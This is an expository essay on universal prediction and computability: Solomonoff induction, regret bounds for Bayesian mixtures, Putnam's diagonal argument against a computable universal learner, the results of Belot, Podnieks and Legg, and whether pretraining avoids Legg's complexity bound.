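# Whether a universal learner must compete with every computable hypothesis, and what computational complexity implies

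## What it means for a learner to compete with a hypothesis

A universal learner is a single procedure meant to learn any learnable pattern. Ordinary learning methods are narrower. Fitting a straight line, for example, will find a steady trend but miss a cycle. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method without this limit. It considers every pattern that a computer program could generate and predicts by combining the programs' forecasts, giving more weight to shorter programs. No computer can carry out this method exactly, so it remains an open question whether a general learner that does run on a computer must do as well as every program or only meet some weaker standard.

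*Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) describes a universal predictor as one that does not depend on the unknown model behind the data, yet performs essentially as well as if that model had been known in advance. Defining "as well" precisely requires a setting, a way of scoring forecasts and a set of competitors.

### Predicting one bit at a time

The usual setting is sequence prediction, in which a learner sees the bits of a string one at a time. Before seeing each bit, it gives a probability that the bit will be 1. Using bits loses little generality, because text, prices and pictures can all be encoded in binary.

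A predictor is a rule that takes the data seen so far and gives probabilities for the next observation. Laplace's rule, one of the oldest, gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next observation is a 1 when k of the first n were 1s. After five thousand years of sunrises, or roughly 1.8 million, it gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Laplace derived the rule by treating each day as an independent toss of the same biased coin. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, says that this assumption is obviously wrong for sunrises, and that people still choose such models today, often because they are easy to use.

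The biased coin is a hypothesis, a candidate description of how the data are produced. A hypothesis usually takes the form of a program or a probability distribution over sequences. The notation μ(x) means the probability that hypothesis μ gives to data beginning with the string x. Every hypothesis yields a predictor, because dividing μ(x followed by 1) by μ(x) gives the probability of a 1 after x. Every predictor also yields a hypothesis, which gives each string the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to its successive bits. If those probabilities were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for a three-bit string, the hypothesis gives that string probability 0.36. Predictors and sources of data are therefore, in Ryabko's phrase, "objects of the same kind". This is convenient for proofs, but it also makes it easy to confuse a claim about one with a claim about the other.

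The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses that a learner considers, or with which its results are compared. The prior is the set of weights the learner gives those hypotheses before it sees any data.

### Scoring forecasts

Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.0145 bits if the event happens and 6.6 bits if it does not. If a predictor gives probability zero to something that then happens, its loss is infinite. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss of a predictor μ on a string x is −log₂ μ(x).

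One good reason to use log loss is that it equals the length of a message. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a race among eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the other four, 1/64 each. Someone who has to report the winners of many races can use a one-bit codeword for the favourite and six-bit codewords for the four outsiders. The reports then average two bits a race, instead of the three needed if all the codewords were the same length. The length of each horse's codeword equals the log loss when that horse wins, so a forecaster who predicts well under log loss can also compress well. Merhav and Feder add that the true probabilities minimise the expected loss, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by reporting different ones.

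Regret is a learner's total loss minus that of a given competitor on the same data. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) describes three versions in current use: the regret on one particular sequence, its average when the competitor's own distribution generates the data, and its largest value over all sequences. A small average regret is a much weaker guarantee than a small worst-case regret, because sequences with low probability barely affect the average.

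Regret is useful only if the set of competitors is limited. For every sequence, some predictor assigns probability 1 to each symbol in turn and so loses nothing, and Merhav and Feder observe that competing against all such predictors "completely misses the essence of prediction". Every predictor also does badly on some sequences. Ryabko shows this by constructing a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit per symbol, while always assigning probability 1/2 would lose exactly one. Without some restriction on the data or the competitors, no predictor can guarantee a smaller loss than that.

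### Programs, description length and time

Solomonoff's restriction was computability. Alan Turing gave the standard definition in 1936 with an imaginary machine. It has an endless tape of cells, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1, a head that scans one cell, and a finite list of rules. At each step, the machine finds the rule for its current state and the scanned symbol, writes a symbol or moves the head, and enters a new state. It halts when no rule applies. A function is computable if some Turing machine calculates its value for every input and then halts, and a predictor is computable if some Turing machine can calculate its probabilities to any requested precision and then halt.

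Nobody has found a reasonable notion of step-by-step calculation that can compute more than Turing machines can. Python, Lisp and Conway's Game of Life can compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can compute anything a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can take a description of any other Turing machine as input and simulate it.

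Each machine has a finite description, so one can number all the machines. The computable predictors are therefore countable, although no algorithm can pick out the machines that always halt.

The length of a program also gives a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but almost certainly no such program can output the results of a million coin flips, because there are so few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The measure depends on the programming language, but for any two universal languages the difference is at most a constant that is the same for all strings, because a program in one can include an interpreter for the other. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a critical review, warns that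 for a single string, a change of language can still alter the complexity by any amount.

A computable hypothesis can take any finite time to run, even longer than the age of the universe. The usual line between practical and impractical is polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. For a 100-bit input, n² is 10,000 steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A learner is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the size of its input and the stated parameters.

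### The Bayesian mixture and its guarantee

Take any countable class of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. Give each a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture, written ξ, is their weighted sum:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

Used as a predictor, the mixture averages the forecasts of its members, and after every bit it multiplies each member's weight by the probability which that member had given to the bit, then rescales. Members that forecast well gain influence. The guarantee follows in two lines. No term of the sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one term, and taking logarithms finishes the job:

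ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x)

regret against i = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μᵢ(x) ≤ −log₂ w(i)

The bound holds for every i and every finite string x. The proof requires no assumption about where the data came from, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the bound for bits that an adversary may have chosen.

For example, suppose one predictor always gives 1 a probability of 0.9, another always gives it 0.1, each has weight 1/2, and the data are 1, 1, 1. The first predictor gives this string a probability of 0.729, the second 0.001, and the mixture 0.365. The first predictor's loss is therefore 0.456 bits and the mixture's is 1.454, so the regret is 0.998 bits, just under the bound of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. The first predictor now has 99.9% of the weight, and the regret will never exceed one bit however many more 1s arrive.

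If a competitor starts with a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture can lose at most 100 bits more than that competitor, however long the data. Over the first hundred symbols, that can be a whole bit per symbol, so the mixture may do no better than the coin-flipper. Over a million symbols, it is at most 0.0001 bits per symbol.

When weights are tied to program length, Solomonoff's predictor loses less than ℓ bits more than any machine that a program of ℓ bits can describe (Young, 2026, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*). It can still do worse than particular machines. On an endless run of zeros, for example, a machine that only prints zeros has no loss, while Solomonoff's predictor has some. "Competing" with a hypothesis thus means losing at most a fixed number of bits more than it does, which is a weaker requirement than matching it bit for bit.

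The bound on the learner's extra loss can be large. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and serious forecasting software is much longer. For a one-megabyte program the bound is eight million bits, which is uninformative for a sequence of a million binary symbols. Ebtekar and colleagues reduce the bound by giving the learner access to existing information, so that a short command can fetch a long program. A competitor can then outpredict the learner only to the extent that its code contains information about the data beyond what the learner can access.

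A limit on the total loss also does not determine when the losses occur. Most may come early, or some may come after the millionth symbol. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no algorithm can find the best bound on the regret of Solomonoff's predictor, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

### Three demands on a universal learner

Writers who call a predictor universal may have any of three properties in mind.

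Reliability requires a learner's forecasts to converge to the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is computable. The mixture over all computable hypotheses is reliable in this sense. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that Solomonoff's predictor converges with probability 1 if some computable distribution generates the data. Similar guarantees exist for other penalties. For example, *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) cites a strategy whose expected average regret over T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T for every computable source.

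Optimality requires the learner's loss to be only slightly greater than that of any computable predictor on any sequence, even one from a source that no program could imitate. The two-line bound shows that the same mixture meets this requirement.

Efficiency requires the learner to achieve reliability or optimality within limited time. Neither reliability nor optimality by itself limits computation, and a mixture has to run its members, which takes more computation as the class grows. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between computing time and data outside the scope of their analysis.

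Reliability is worth having to the extent that the world produces its data computably, a claim about physics that Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who knew of no reason why nature should share the computability limits of statisticians. Optimality compares the learner with rival methods, whatever nature is like. Any forecasting method that someone builds is an algorithm, so a learner that keeps up with all algorithms keeps up with everything its makers could have used instead. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that although nobody can show that induction will succeed, it may be possible to show that it succeeds wherever any method would.

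Learning every source in a class and competing with every predictor in it differ mathematically as well as in motive. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (Ryabko, 2011) treats a class of processes both as possible sources of the data and as a set of rival predictors. It also considers an intermediate problem, in which the source may lie outside the class but some member of the class predicts it well. Under average log loss, learning the sources is strictly easier than the intermediate problem, which is strictly easier than competing with the predictors on arbitrary data. For the class of all stationary processes, those whose statistics stay the same over time, some predictor learns every source in the class, but no predictor does as well as every member of the class on arbitrary data.

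Conversely, a strong form of optimality does imply reliability. Suppose a learner's regret against every computable predictor stays below a constant that depends only on that predictor, and suppose the true source is computable. Then the source is itself one of the predictors the learner competes with. The learner's expected extra loss relative to the source is never negative at any step, and its sum over all steps is finite, so the gap between the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities must shrink to zero.

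In Solomonoff's setting, the computable hypotheses are countable, so a single mixture over a list of them is both reliable and optimal, and there seems little reason to distinguish the two properties. The two-line proof needs such a list, so it does not cover the stationary processes, which are uncountable. The distinction matters again when the mixture has to be a program, because the mixture over all computable predictors is not computable.

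### Samples and agents

Sequence prediction is the most general of the common settings, but much of learning theory is about learning a rule that sorts cases into two kinds, from labelled examples drawn independently from one distribution. Leslie Valiant gave the standard account, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in 1984. *PHYS771 Lecture 15*, Granade's write-up of a lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, goes through the proof. A rule is bad if it errs on at least a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If there are N rules, the chance that any bad one agrees with all m examples is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ, which falls below δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(N/δ). With 2¹⁰⁰ rules and both ε and δ at one per cent, about 7,400 examples are enough.

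The logarithm of the number of hypotheses plays the same role here as −log w(i) does for a mixture, and with N equal weights the mixture's bound is exactly log₂ N. However, Valiant's theorem requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the examples, which the mixture bound does not. The sample count also leaves out the work of finding a rule that fits the examples, which can be far harder than gathering them. A set of examples also differs from a sequence. Young points out that stringing the examples together can add information they lack on their own, for instance if someone has sorted them first.

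Agents raise a different difficulty because their actions change what they later observe. A forecaster's predictions don't affect the data, so we can ask what a rival would have lost on the same bits. But a rival agent that acted differently would have seen different data. The standard idealised agent, AIXI, plans its actions using Solomonoff's prior over computable environments, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is not computable either. For forecasting alone, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the guarantee that the universal mixture's predictions become accurate with enough observations from any computable source. Comparable guarantees for agents are harder to prove. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this to generality, since proofs about an agent meant for a vast range of environments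 cannot use the simplifying assumptions that usually make convergence proofs work.

For prediction alone, the mixture shows that reliability and optimality are coherent goals if computation is unlimited. This leaves open which of reliability, optimality and efficiency a learner that runs on a computer can have, and which it needs to count as general.

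## Why no computable learner can match every computable predictor

No learner that runs on a computer can be reliable for every computable source, and none can be optimal against every computable predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963, the year before Solomonoff published his method. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. He said in a radio lecture that a computer programmed with the right formula would be a "cleverest possible" learning machine. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument that no such machine can exist and examines the ways around it.

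### Building a sequence against the learner

Putnam required that the formula eventually pick up any computable pattern, since scientists' actual methods would, and that it be computable, since otherwise it would not be a method. Sterkenburg gives a short modern proof that these conditions conflict, using the same construction as Ryabko's proof that every predictor does badly on some sequence. For any computable predictor p, the construction makes each bit of the sequence the one to which p gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.

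The sequence is computable too, because generating it only requires running p. A program that generates it also yields a predictor that gives each bit probability 1 and so has zero loss. But p has a loss of at least one bit at every step, so its regret after n steps is at least n. Also, p is not reliable, since the true probability of each next bit is 1 and p never gives it more than 1/2.

A program that can only calculate p's probabilities to a requested precision may never be able to confirm an exact tie. It can instead calculate them more precisely at each step and choose the bit that looks less likely. If the error is below 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second and so on, the approximation lowers p's guaranteed loss by less than two bits over the whole sequence.

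Laplace's rule gives an example. Before any data, it assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, so the tie makes the first bit a 0. It then assigns probability 1/3 to a 1, so the second bit is a 1. After one 1 in two bits, the probability is back to 1/2 and the third bit is a 0. The sequence continues 010101… forever. Laplace's rule loses exactly one bit on each 0 and a little more on each 1, starting with 1.58 bits and then 1.32. Its total loss is 103 bits after 100 symbols and about 1,005 after 1,000. A predictor that starts with 0 and then predicts the opposite of the previous bit with certainty loses nothing.

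Mixing Laplace's rule and the alternating predictor with equal weights limits the total loss on 0101… to one bit, but the mixture is a new computable predictor and has its own bad sequence. That sequence starts with a 1, because the mixture gives an initial 1 a probability of only 1/4. This eliminates the alternating predictor, leaving only Laplace's rule. The next bit is a 0, and after that the sequence is 010101… again.

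Carnap replied that a formula need not learn every computable pattern. He would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example was a sequence that is red at exactly the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish it, so an adequate formula should be able to as well. Carnap's restriction avoids the theorem only by giving up the claim to universality. Laplace's rule would still fail under this restriction, because it cannot learn the sequence 0101…, which follows a law of finite span.

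Some learners predict the next bit itself instead of giving it a probability. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) show that for every such computable learner there is a computable sequence it gets wrong at every step. Making random choices does not help the learner much. A program can simulate the learner enough times to estimate which bit it is less likely to predict at each step. On the sequence made of those bits, the learner does no better than guessing. The program that generates the bad sequence is barely longer than the learner's own, which is the basis of Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex.

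### Why the mixture over all computable predictors is not computable

Putnam thought that the problem lay with Carnap's approach and that ordinary scientific practice avoided it. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they can use the earliest proposal that fits all the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, scientists following this method will eventually adopt and keep it.

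Sterkenburg argues, following the philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, that the weakness of Putnam's method is that it relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. If a program generates the supply, the whole method is computable and the proof applies to it, so some computable hypothesis must be missing. If the supply is uncomputable, it is unclear why Carnap's formula should not get the same supply. One can still defend Putnam's method as a general recipe, because for every computable hypothesis some version of the recipe would find it. Bayesian mixtures are a general recipe in the same sense, because one can always put the hypothesis in the class. The argument against Carnap's formula therefore counts equally against every method.

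No program can produce a complete list of computable hypotheses. Call a function total if it has a value for every input, and suppose a program could list all the total computable functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1. A program can calculate g(i) by finding the i-th function on the list, running it on i and adding one, so g is total and computable. But g differs from each fᵢ on input i, so it is missing from the list, which therefore was not complete. This is called a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of the table with functions as rows and inputs as columns. The same reasoning works for sequences of bits, using a new sequence whose k-th bit is the opposite of the k-th bit of the k-th sequence on the list.

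The computable predictors are countable, so a list of them exists mathematically, and so does the mixture ξ over that list. But no program can compute ξ. If one could, a program could also generate a sequence z by always choosing a next bit to which ξ gives probability at most 1/2, so ξ would give the first t bits of z a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. Since z would then be computable, some predictor on the list would give it probability 1. The mixture's guarantee is that ξ would then give every initial stretch of z at least that predictor's weight. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, these bounds contradict each other at step 101. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this argument to prove that Solomonoff's prior is not computable.

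Hutter (2003) states in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that no computable predictor, whether or not it is a mixture, keeps its regret against each computable predictor below a constant.

### Approximating probabilities from below

Solomonoff suggested several methods, including the mixture over computable hypotheses, which he knew was uncomputable. The version now named after him uses a larger class of hypotheses. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made it rigorous around 1970.

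Functions give the simplest example of why the class is enlarged. Suppose the list also includes partial functions, whose programs may run forever on some inputs. A program can produce this list by going through all the Turing machines without checking whether they halt. The function g is now on the list, say at number j. Computing g(j) then requires computing g(j) and adding one, so the computation never finishes. This is not a contradiction, because a partial function need not have a value at j.

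Levin did something similar for probabilities. Consider a machine that reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, which it never erases. If the input comes from coin flips, the machine defines a hypothesis ν, where ν(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Some machines can write x and then run forever without writing anything more. For these machines, ν(x0) + ν(x1) can be less than ν(x), and the difference is the probability that the output ends at x. A function that is allowed this shortfall is called a semimeasure. A program can list all the machines and therefore all their semimeasures, which include every computable hypothesis.

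These are exactly the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. For any string x, the program produces numbers that never decrease and that converge to ν(x), but there may be no way to tell how close the latest one is. Solomonoff's prior M is the semimeasure of a universal machine. Each program p that makes the machine write x, and has no shorter prefix that does, contributes 2^(−length of p) to M(x). We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding each contribution when it appears. If programs of five and seven bits have written x so far, M(x) is at least 1/32 + 1/128, or about 0.039. A three-bit program that is still running may later write x and add 0.125, or it may never do so.

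M belongs to the class of semimeasures that can be approximated from below. For every semimeasure ν in this class, there is a positive constant c such that M(x) is at least c·ν(x) for every string x. M's regret against ν is therefore at most −log₂ c on any data, as with an ordinary mixture. Hutter compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures at different levels of computability and finds that only this one has a member with this property. If all possible learning methods were in this class, M would be an optimal method and also one of the possible ones.

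### Why the argument returns for predictions

M assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to a 1 following x. A program can approximate both M(x1) and M(x) from below, but raising the estimate of M(x) lowers the estimated ratio.

In the example above, suppose that the five-bit program writes a 1 after x and the seven-bit program writes a 0. The ratio of the two approximations is then 0.8. If the three-bit program later writes x followed by 0, the ratio drops to 0.19. If a two-bit program then writes x followed by 1, the ratio rises to 0.68. The ratio converges, which makes the predictions "limit computable", but it can move in either direction along the way, and nothing indicates when it is close to its limit.

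Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof, close to Putnam's original. Putnam did not require the formula to be fully computable, only that, for any computable pattern, one could work out how many more confirming observations would push the probability of the next one above 1/2. If a program could approximate M's predictions from below, it would eventually confirm any prediction above 1/2. We could use it to build a sequence that starts with 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so M comes to expect another 1, and the program eventually confirms that its probability is above 1/2. We then add a 0, return to 1s until the program confirms this again, add another 0, and so on. The sequence is computable, but M's predictions never converge on it because M favours a 1 just before each of these 0s. This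 contradicts M's reliability on every computable sequence, so the program cannot exist.

This undermines the claim that M is optimal. Learning methods have to give predictions, and M's predictions are only limit computable. If limit-computable predictors count as methods, M should compete with all of them, but it cannot. For any limit-computable predictor, always choosing the next bit it considers less likely produces a limit-computable sequence on which it fails. The proof is the same as the original, except that the calculation may now use an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. Stronger oracles give higher levels of computability, and Sterkenburg concludes that no level contains a predictor that is optimal for that level.

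Defenders of Solomonoff induction have several replies. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka observed in 1965 that any optimal strategy must be uncomputable, so uncomputability is hardly a defect in a candidate. But if computability is a real requirement, then no universal method exists. The same objection applies to the suggestion that M is the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, since M satisfies neither a strict demand for computability nor an unrestricted demand for generality.

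Leike and Hutter defend limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal because it provides an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. But a forecaster has to give a number before the next bit arrives, so something must determine when to stop. If a program decides, the forecaster is using a computable predictor and Putnam's proof applies. If no program could decide, the forecaster cannot carry out the method. I see no flaw in this objection to calling M a method, but it does not address the separate dispute over M's use as a theoretical benchmark.

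A more modest defence claims only that the mixture is reliable, not that it is optimal. Hutter holds that, for prediction, it does not matter in itself whether the mixture belongs to its own class, only whether it is computable in some sense. Sterkenburg answers that if an uncomputable learner is acceptable, the plain mixture over computable hypotheses is the more natural choice, because its probabilities sum to one, with no leak. However, Leike and Hutter show that removing the leak from M by excluding programs whose output stops makes it not even limit computable for some universal machines. This gives some reason to keep the semimeasures, although the result covers only this construction, not every leak-free mixture.

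The meaning of the leak is also unclear. Miyabe, in *General Learning Theory*, interprets the missing probability as belief that the learner will assign only after further computation. Others interpret it as the probability that the data, or the universe, will end. Sterkenburg objects that if such an ending is possible, one could encode it in the data like anything else.

### Learners that may fail to answer

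The proofs so far concern learners that always give a prediction. A separate line of research has studied how dropping that requirement changes what is possible. In 1967, E. Mark Gold examined learners that guess which program is generating the data and eventually settle on a correct one. Lenore and Manuel Blum (1975) and, in the same decade, Jānis Bārzdiņš and Kārlis Podnieks developed the theory, including the version in which the learner only has to predict the next bit. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* brings these results together and extends them to Bayesian learners.

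Belot counts errors instead of log loss. A learner masters a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. In learning by enumeration, the learner goes through a list of hypotheses and predicts with the first one that fits the data. Without computational limits, this works for any countable class, because only finitely many wrong hypotheses come before the right one and the data eventually rule out each of them.

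Bārzdiņš proved in 1972 that a computable learner that always answers can eventually predict every sequence in a class without error if and only if some computable list contains the whole class. Given such a list, the learner can add every finite string followed by endless 0s, so that some sequence on the list always fits the data so far, and then learn by enumeration. Conversely, given the learner, a program can build a list by extending each finite string with the learner's predictions. This list contains every sequence the learner eventually predicts without error, because each such sequence follows the predictions after the learner's last error.

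Some classes of sequences are easy to learn even though no computable list includes all their members. Given a numbering of all Turing machines, a sequence is self-describing if it starts with k 0s followed by a 1, and machine number k generates the whole sequence. A learner can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, count the 0s before it, and then run the machine with that number. This learner makes only one error on any self-describing sequence. On other data it may never make a prediction, because the machine it runs may never halt.

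No computable learner that always makes a prediction can match every computable predictor. A standard theorem of computability theory allows a program to use its own number. So for any such learner, there is a program that writes as many 0s as its own number, then a 1, and then the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. This output is self-describing, because the number of opening 0s identifies the program that produces it, but the learner gets every bit after the first 1 wrong. Learning by enumeration also fails, because it masters only sequences on a computable list. Belot describes a class of sequences that one computable learner masters completely, while every learner by enumeration fails to beat chance on at least one of them.

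Belot points to a result of Podnieks that does not depend on self-describing sequences, which may look like a coding trick. There is a computable learner whose error rate falls to zero on every computable sequence. After n bits, it runs all the machines numbered up to log₂ n in parallel, looking for one that reproduces the data and gives a next bit, which it then predicts. On a sequence generated by machine N, the learner fails at most 2ᴺ + log₂ n times in the first n bits. If N is 20 and n is a billion, it fails on at most about 0.1% of the bits.

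This learner escapes Putnam's construction because generating the bad sequence requires waiting for each prediction, and at some point the learner never gives one. It therefore isn't a predictor in the sense used so far. But Podnieks also proved that no computable learner masters every computable sequence, whether or not it always answers. If one did, every finite string would have some continuation after which the learner gives a prediction. A program could search for such a continuation, add the opposite of the predicted bit, and repeat, producing a computable sequence on which the learner errs infinitely often.

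A Bayesian learner can imitate any of these learners by giving the bit it predicts a probability above 1/2, though perhaps only slightly above. Belot's construction starts with a probability of 1/2 for the next bit and runs the original learner. If that learner predicts 0 after k steps of calculation, the probability of a 0 rises to 1/2 + 10⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and if it predicts 1, the probability of a 0 falls below 1/2 by the same amount. If it never answers, the probability stays at 1/2. A program can calculate this probability to any requested precision, because a long calculation can affect only distant decimal places.

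However, the Bayesian may favor the right bit only slightly. If the learner answers after three steps, the Bayesian gives the right bit a probability of 0.5001 and has a log loss of 0.9997 bits. It can be right every time and still have almost the same log loss as a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2, which is why this result is consistent with Putnam's. Belot proves that some lack of confidence is unavoidable. A computable prior can become nearly certain of the next bit on every sequence in a class only if some computable list contains the whole class. If no such list exists, its probabilities on some sequences must keep returning to within any given distance of 1/2.

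A computable prior that favors the correct next symbol from some point on in every self-describing sequence also cannot give probability 1 to the set of computable sequences. A Bayesian with a computable prior who is certain that the data are computable must therefore either leave that knowledge out of the prior or fail to learn some sequences that other computable learners can learn.

### What a computable learner can still do

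Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. But no single computable sequence defeats them all. Legg and colleagues note that every computable sequence has a computable predictor that gets it right, and that this predictor need be only slightly more complex than the sequence.

A computable learner can still compete with any class of predictors that a program can list, provided that one program can calculate every member's forecasts. The learner is a mixture that gives the i-th member a weight of 2⁻ⁱ and includes the coin-flipper so that no string has probability zero. Its regret against the i-th member is at most i bits on any data. The mixture is computable even if the list is infinite, because the members after the twentieth have a total weight of less than one in a million, and a program can include more of them whenever it needs more precision. The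 sequence that defeats the mixture is still computable, but no predictor on the list can do well on it.

One can then add a predictor for that sequence to the list to obtain a more general learner, and repeat this without end, so no computable learner is the most general. Miyabe instead studies the properties that all sufficiently general computable predictors share. A property counts as shared if there is some computable predictor P such that every computable predictor with bounded regret against P has the property. For any computable source, a sufficiently general predictor has finite expected total error, but its forecasts converge more slowly than any computable rate, so generality slows convergence even for learners that are not universal.

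In Belot's account of Blum and Blum's result, a class of sequences fits on a computable list exactly when a single computable time limit covers every member, with finitely many exceptions allowed for each. The limit may be enormous. Putnam's construction is consistent with this result, since the obvious way to generate the bad sequence is to run the learner at every step, which takes at least as long as the learner does.

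## What universality costs a computable learner in program length, samples and mistakes

Adding predictors to a computable learner's list makes it more general, but each gain in generality has a drawback, and one such drawback is a longer program. Solomonoff's method takes only a few lines to state, though no computer can carry it out. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves that no computable method is almost as general and just as simple.

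### Program length

Legg's predictors always output a next bit instead of a probability. A predictor learns to predict a sequence, or "masters" it in Belot's terms, if it makes only finitely many errors on it, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. Computing time and memory are unlimited. Because these conditions are lenient, an impossibility result under them is stronger.

On these terms, a short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if a million random bits come first. Legg therefore sets a stricter requirement, that the predictor learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity at most n, meaning every sequence that some program of n bits or fewer can generate. He proves that any such predictor must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant that does not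 depend on n.

The proof adds one step to Putnam's construction. For any predictor p, the program that generates a sequence p fails to learn is only c bits longer than the shortest program for p, where c is the same for every p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it fails to learn must have complexity above n, so p's own complexity must be above n − c. If c were 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits would need more than 9,900 bits.

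Legg also shows that little more than n bits is enough. Let h be the number of programs of n bits or fewer that go on producing output forever. The predictor stores h. To predict the next bit, it runs all the programs of n bits or fewer in parallel until h of them have produced one bit more than the data so far, then uses the next bit from the first program whose output matches the data. Once the data are long enough, only the h programs with endless output can produce that many bits, so they are the only candidates left. Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, storing it takes about n bits, which is nearly the whole length of the predictor. No short program could calculate h from n, because the predictor could then store that program and n, which takes about log n bits, instead of h, and would be shorter than the theorem allows.

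Any consistent system of axioms that can express statements about predictors has a threshold m. For n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even though infinitely many such statements are true. Legg shows this by adapting Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a program searches the system's proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and then outputs that predictor. The program needs only the axioms and the number n, so its length grows like log n. The predictor it outputs would then have a complexity of about log n, but learning all those sequences requires a complexity of about n. This is impossible for large n, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

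So for n = 10,000, anyone can write down the template of a predictor that works and fill in a candidate value of h. If the value is too high, the predictor will eventually wait forever, and if it is too low, the predictor may leave out slow programs. Nobody can prove which value is right. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

That conclusion depends on wanting to predict sequences that nobody could compute very far in practice, because only those require a long predictor. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose n-th bit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps, and any other computable limit could replace 2ⁿ. After n bits of data, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one whose output matches the data. But covering so many sequences makes it slow.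 After 100 bits, it needs up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make one prediction.

### Whether pretraining avoids the bound

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on universal agents, applies Legg's theorem to machine learning in *Paradigms for computation* (2025). He thinks the theorem essentially rules out a "simple, general, high-performance online learner". An online learner learns from the same stream of data it is tested on.

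I don't think the theorem rules out a simple learner that also performs well, because it is about which sequences a predictor eventually learns, not how quickly. Legg's short predictor is simple and, for any sequence of practical interest, general. Its only fault is its performance. Showing that no simple learner can perform well would require a separate argument about computing time or the amount of data.

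Wyeth qualifies his own claim for a different reason. The program that trains a large language model is fairly short, but it processes a vast amount of text before anyone uses the model. Wyeth points out in his earlier post *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) that people compare these models with Solomonoff induction because of what the models learn from a prompt. At that stage, the learner is the trained model, which is very complicated.

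He shows with a simple example that this gap in the argument is real. A short program can treat the beginning of its input as the description of a learning algorithm and run that algorithm on the rest. The program stays short however complicated the algorithm is. Legg's bad sequence comes from simulating the predictor, and an adversary who has not seen the beginning of the input cannot do that. A learner pretrained on data hidden from the adversary can therefore be far more powerful than the length of its source code would allow.

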